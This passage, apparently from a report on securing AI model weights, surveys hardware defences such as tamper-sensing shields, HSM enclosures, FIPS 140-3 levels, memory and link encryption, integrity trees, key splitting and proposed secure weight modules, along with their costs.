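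Other sensors are designed to detect the laser itself. Ordinary silicon light sensors miss the lasers used to heat a circuit, because each photon carries too little energy to free an electron. Designers can instead detect the heat with a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters whose switching rate depends partly on temperature. If the rate changes unexpectedly, the chip can erase its keys. Such defences need testing against real attacks, since Mitard and colleagues found in 2025 that some on-chip sensors were insufficient.

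### AMD's Versal TR

On 12 November 2026 AMD announced Versal TR, a line of chips with a second piece of silicon bonded over the entire back of the main chip (press release carried by TechPowerUp as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). Sensors in the second piece detect physical attacks, and the device won't start if someone has tampered with that piece or removed it. AMD describes these as the first FPGA-based devices with built-in protection against attacks through the back of the chip.

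The devices can also detect disturbances on two supply voltages at once, and a sensor tracks the ageing of their memory elements. AMD describes this sensor only as an extra safeguard for keys. The company may have added it in response to the burn-in effect that once let researchers recover keys from an old bank module.

AMD expects to ship the first samples in the second half of 2027 and to start production in the first half of 2028. Until then, AMD's description is the only evidence that the shield works.

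AMD's Versal TR chips are embedded chips, not data-centre accelerators. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, lists the intended customers as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. Other Versal chips go into cars, aircraft and telecoms equipment, according to HotHardware's *New AMD Versal SoCs Deliver Big Bandwidth Wins Via On-Package LPDDR5X*. The fastest Versal TR performs up to 369 trillion operations a second. One GPU in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack performs 50,000 trillion, according to VentureBeat, which is about 135 times as many. That ratio overstates the GPU's advantage, because its figure is for 4-bit numbers and AMD's is for 8-bit ones, but the two products are clearly in different classes.

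Versal TR could still protect a small model in a drone or an industrial machine, where the holder has unlimited time with the hardware. It also shows that a major chip maker now considers attacks through the back of the chip common or damaging enough to justify a second piece of silicon. For customers whose older 7-series FPGAs are at higher risk of physical attack, AMD suggests a protective enclosure or a coating that makes the chip's packaging hard to remove.

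### Enclosures that erase their keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small sealed computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Its enclosure is the best-developed example of tamper response.

One common design surrounds the electronics with a mesh of fine conductors. A circuit continually measures the mesh's electrical properties. If someone cuts or displaces the mesh, the readings change and the module erases its keys. Researchers have also proposed filling an enclosure with radio waves and monitoring their reflections, which a hole or a new object would change.

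If the stored data is encrypted, the module only needs to erase the 32-byte key. Overwriting a terabyte of weights would take much longer, so an enclosure around an accelerator would work best if the weights outside the processor were encrypted too.

Detecting tampering normally requires power, so an enclosure no longer offers protection once its battery has run down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests keeping the hardware powered during shipping, as shippers already do for refrigerated goods.

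A less demanding option is to derive the key from the enclosure. Manufacturing leaves small differences between enclosures, and a circuit can measure them when the device starts and calculate a key from them. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function, or PUF. Damage to the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the key or decrypt its contents. The device doesn't store the key while it is off, so it doesn't need a battery then. Once the device is running, the key is in memory, and the same circuit monitors the enclosure for intrusion.

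Some proposed tamper responses destroy the chip as well as its keys, for example with a reactive layer that burns through the circuits. This would stop an attacker from reusing the hardware, which matters for treaties that limit computation. Destroying the chip adds little protection for the weights if the keys are already gone, and it makes a false alarm much more expensive.

### What an HSM's rating guarantees

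HSM makers usually have their products tested against FIPS 140-3, the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, published in 2019. It has four levels, which cover software and management as well as hardware. The physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | An opaque housing, with seals or coatings that show tampering |
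| 3 | A strong housing that erases unencrypted keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases unencrypted keys, plus protection against abnormal temperatures, abnormal voltages and fault injection |

Level 2 is therefore mainly meant to leave evidence of tampering, and Level 4 to make the device respond to it. Level 2 suits an owner who inspects the device regularly, but it does little for a company whose weights are in a hostile operator's building, because an inspector would see the broken seal only after the weights had been stolen. Many commercial HSMs are rated at Level 3, and a few have reached Level 4.

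A level records which protections a laboratory has tested, but not the cost of an attack, which ENISA's scoring scheme for smartcards tries to estimate. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also observe in *AI Security Priorities* that the standard was not explicitly designed for attacks by states. A Level 4 rating is good evidence that a device can resist a thief with ordinary tools, but much weaker evidence that it can resist an intelligence agency.

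Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 in their draft SL5 standard, but only for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. Each connection must have two of these devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Level 3 is high enough, and suggest that a company with government help might prefer encryptors certified by the US National Security Agency.

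An HSM is much easier to seal than an accelerator because it performs a few well-understood operations, produces little heat, and sends out little data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and fast links between chips as the main difficulties, because both have to cross the enclosure's boundary. The paper also found little evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. None of the newer proposals for accelerators includes test results from a working enclosure.

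### Encrypting memory and links

An enclosure around one accelerator doesn't cover the host server's memory. Encrypting that memory protects it, provided the encryption avoids the repeating ciphertext that the 2025 interposer attacks exploited.

AMD has shown that a commercial chip can include stronger protection. ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes an embedded chip that encrypts its memory and uses rolling counters to block replay. It also supports encryption on its PCIe links. These claims come from AMD's conference presentation, not a test, and the memory the chip protects is far smaller and slower than an AI server's.

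Server makers gave up write counters because they need so much space. Model weights are easier to protect because they don't change while the service runs. The processor can protect them without counters, by checking that each piece of the model is the one the owner loaded.

*Tessera* (2026), a design for streaming encrypted weights into small accelerators, explains that encryption hides the weights but doesn't prevent someone with access to the memory from altering them. Even a few changed bits could reduce a model's accuracy or cause errors of the attacker's choosing. The paper proposes an integrity tree as a future addition. The processor would calculate a short fingerprint of each piece of the model, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single one, the root, represents the whole model. If anyone altered a piece, the recalculated fingerprints would no longer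 match the root, which is kept on the chip, and the processor would stop loading the data.

Suppose the processor divides a terabyte of weights into pieces of 4,096 bytes and uses 32-byte fingerprints. The fingerprints of the roughly 244 million pieces take up 7.8 gigabytes. The higher levels of the tree add about as much again, for a total of 1.6 per cent of the model's size. Only the 32-byte root needs space on the chip, so storage is not a serious obstacle.

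Speed is a bigger obstacle to encrypting HBM. According to VentureBeat's figures, each Vera Rubin GPU reads its HBM at about 22 terabytes a second, and the processor would have to decrypt and check data at that rate. Its NVLink connections to other GPUs carry 3.6 terabytes a second, about a sixth as much. This difference may partly explain why NVIDIA has announced encryption for its links but has not clearly announced it for its HBM.

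VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin rack encrypts every bus, which would prevent someone who tapped a cable from reading the traffic. VentureBeat doesn't mention whether the encryption covers the connection between each processor and its HBM.

### Making one lost key worth less

Every protection described so far may eventually fail, so an owner should also limit what an attacker gains when one does. The worst arrangement is a key that many devices share. Mitard and colleagues note that an attacker who extracts such a key from one chip can break the others too. Giving each of 10,000 devices its own key would limit the same attack to one device.

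The owner can encrypt a separate copy of the model's weights for each server, using a different key for each. At an illustrative 5 gigabytes a second, encrypting a terabyte takes only a little over three minutes. A thief then needs both a server's key and that server's copy of the file, but anyone who gets both has the whole model.

Frequently replacing keys has a similar limit. It works well for a key that grants permission, since a key server can reject an old key. But if a thief copied the encrypted weights last month and later obtains last month's key, they can decrypt that copy even if the owner has since replaced the key. Changing the weights themselves would require further training.

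The owner can't replace the permanent identity key in a chip's fuses at all. Until someone notices its theft, a key server can limit the damage by demanding several independent kinds of evidence before it releases anything. For the most sensitive operations on weights, Thiergart and colleagues want two people to give approval, with the rule enforced by cryptography. For example, a key *k* can be divided into two parts,

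*k* = *a* ⊕ *b*,

where *a* is a random string of bits. Either part alone reveals nothing about *k*. This protects against one corrupt employee or one compromised key store. It doesn't protect a running server, which has to hold the complete key while it decrypts the weights.

Some researchers want to make a stolen copy of the weights useless. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes using a PUF inside an in-memory accelerator to tie a model to one chip, so that the weights produce correct results only on that chip. The paper also describes building the weights permanently into the transistors. There would be no file to copy, but the chip would hold the whole model even when it was switched off. Today's accelerators lose their weights when they lose power, so theft, repair and disposal would be riskier with this design.

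### What the SL5 draft demands of accelerators

Most existing protection for keys covers only a small security processor. Thiergart and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for AI accelerators. Their draft requires tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in readable form, including the compute cores and accelerator memory. Each organization chooses the mechanism based on its own risk assessment.

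The accelerator must also:

- keep its keys in a dedicated store that the host can't read;
- encrypt all traffic to other accelerators;
- control access to its own memory, so that even an administrator of the host can't override it;
- run only code that carries a valid signature.

The requirement that an accelerator control access to its own memory addresses a weakness that TEE.fail exposed. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the CPU's protected environment to isolate its memory and check code. An attacker who defeats the CPU's protection has therefore also defeated much of the GPU's. They cite Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as evidence that an accelerator can protect its data without trusting the CPU.

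No commercial accelerator is known to meet the whole list. Buyers can't add most of these features later, because the maker has to include them before it sends the design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues tell AI companies to negotiate with chip makers while the architecture is still open. They say it is unresolved whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. A chip due out by their target of 2028 or 2029 is probably well into its design already, so a company that hasn't asked for these features may have to wait for the following generation.

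### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, the secure weight module. Their July 2026 agenda, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists, ranks confidential computing fourth and the module eighth in importance among priorities for AI security. The ranking reflects what a fairly small group of experts considers important and doesn't imply that they think the module would be easy or cheap to build.

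The secure weight module would hold the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary. It would accept prompts, return answers and do almost nothing else, with no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. A confidential GPU server, by contrast, depends on dozens of components, including an operating system and drivers, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights.

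Gekker and colleagues suggest a chip with two separate memories. The owner would write the weights once into the first, and the second would hold prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections would let the arithmetic units use the weights but prevent anything from copying them into the second memory. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only permitted operations. Such a chip might be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that its critical protections work, which would be impractical for a modern GPU.

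The idea resembles putting an HSM around a model, but Gekker and colleagues consider it substantially harder. The module must contain the equivalent of a full GPU. Cryptographers have spent decades working out which operations an HSM can perform without revealing its keys, but nobody has done comparable work for AI models.

An attacker could use many of a model's answers to train an imitation, a technique known as distillation. The module could return less detail and monitor for suspicious patterns of questions, but Gekker and colleagues accept that the problem remains open for many uses. Distillation is a risk for every model that answers the public's questions, however well the hardware protects it.

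They aim to keep the loss of performance below 10 per cent. Leading firms estimate that resistance to tampering by states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. A trillion-weight model would also need several sealed modules rather than one if each held about as much data as today's GPUs, and the modules would have to exchange data over encrypted links.

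### The costs of protection

Security and performance conflict most directly over heat. A large GPU in a flip-chip package loses most of its heat through the back of its silicon, which a shield has to cover. Any layer added there must conduct heat very well, or the chip will have to run more slowly. A sealed enclosure also makes cooling harder, because coolant has to get in and out without leaving an opening that an attacker could use. AMD's announcement does not indicate whether the Versal TR's shield would work on a 700-watt chip.

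Sealing also complicates repair. A technician can't replace a faulty part inside an enclosure that erases its keys when opened, so the operator has to replace the whole unit. This is expensive in large clusters, where hardware fails every day.

False alarms can be just as disruptive. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years (an invented figure), a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would have more than four a day. If each alarm erased keys, it might interrupt a training run. If it destroyed the chip, at $30,000 each, false alarms would cost the operator about $130,000 a day. Makers will therefore be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive, and so less likely to detect a careful attacker.

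Bonding a shield to a processor can fail, which lowers yield, the share of chips that work when they leave the factory. If it failed 2 per cent of the time (also an invented figure), the manufacturer would lose one in 50 good processors. A defence contractor could tolerate that, but the lost sales would matter to a company that can sell every accelerator it makes.

Some of these drawbacks would probably shrink with experience. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that researchers have not extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips, and proposes starting with FPGAs if accelerator makers won't cooperate. Until someone runs such tests, estimates of the slowdown or the false-alarm rate are mostly guesses.

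### Years of design against falling prices

New protection reaches customers slowly. AMD's shielded chips are planned for production in 2028, ten years after the key recovery of 2018. By 2020, the equipment for the attack had already become five to ten times cheaper.

A designer has to allow for further falls. Suppose an attack costs *C* when design begins, the design takes *d* years, the chip then serves for *s* years, and the price of the attack halves every *h* years. By the end of the chip's service, the attack costs

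*C* / 2ᵏ, where *k* = (*d* + *s*) / *h*.

No published series of prices gives a reliable value for the halving time *h*. The lowest published price for reading a complete key optically hasn't fallen since 2020. The earlier drop, spread over the eight years from 2018 to 2026, amounts to a halving roughly every three years. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about five over four years of design and three of service. A designer who wanted the attack to cost at least $1 million throughout the chip's life would therefore have to aim for about $5 million at the start of design.

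This is a rough guide, since it rests on two prices for an attack on one model of FPGA and assumes that the target stays the same. New accelerators have smaller transistors and more layers of wiring, which can make them harder to attack even as equipment gets cheaper. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that the electron microscopes and ion-beam machines used against chips are becoming cheaper.

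Frequent replacement of accelerators helps defenders somewhat. The same paper assumes a working life of about three years and argues that each new generation can fix known flaws and force attackers to start again. This is plausible for attacks that depend on a particular chip's layout, but less convincing for attacks on memory traffic, because researchers had working attacks on DDR4 and DDR5 servers within about a month of each other.

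An owner can change how keys are managed without waiting for new chips. They can remove a retired processor from the trusted list today, or start encrypting a separate copy of the weights for each server within weeks. These are the only measures described here that an owner can adjust as quickly as attack prices change, though they don't stop anyone from reading a chip.
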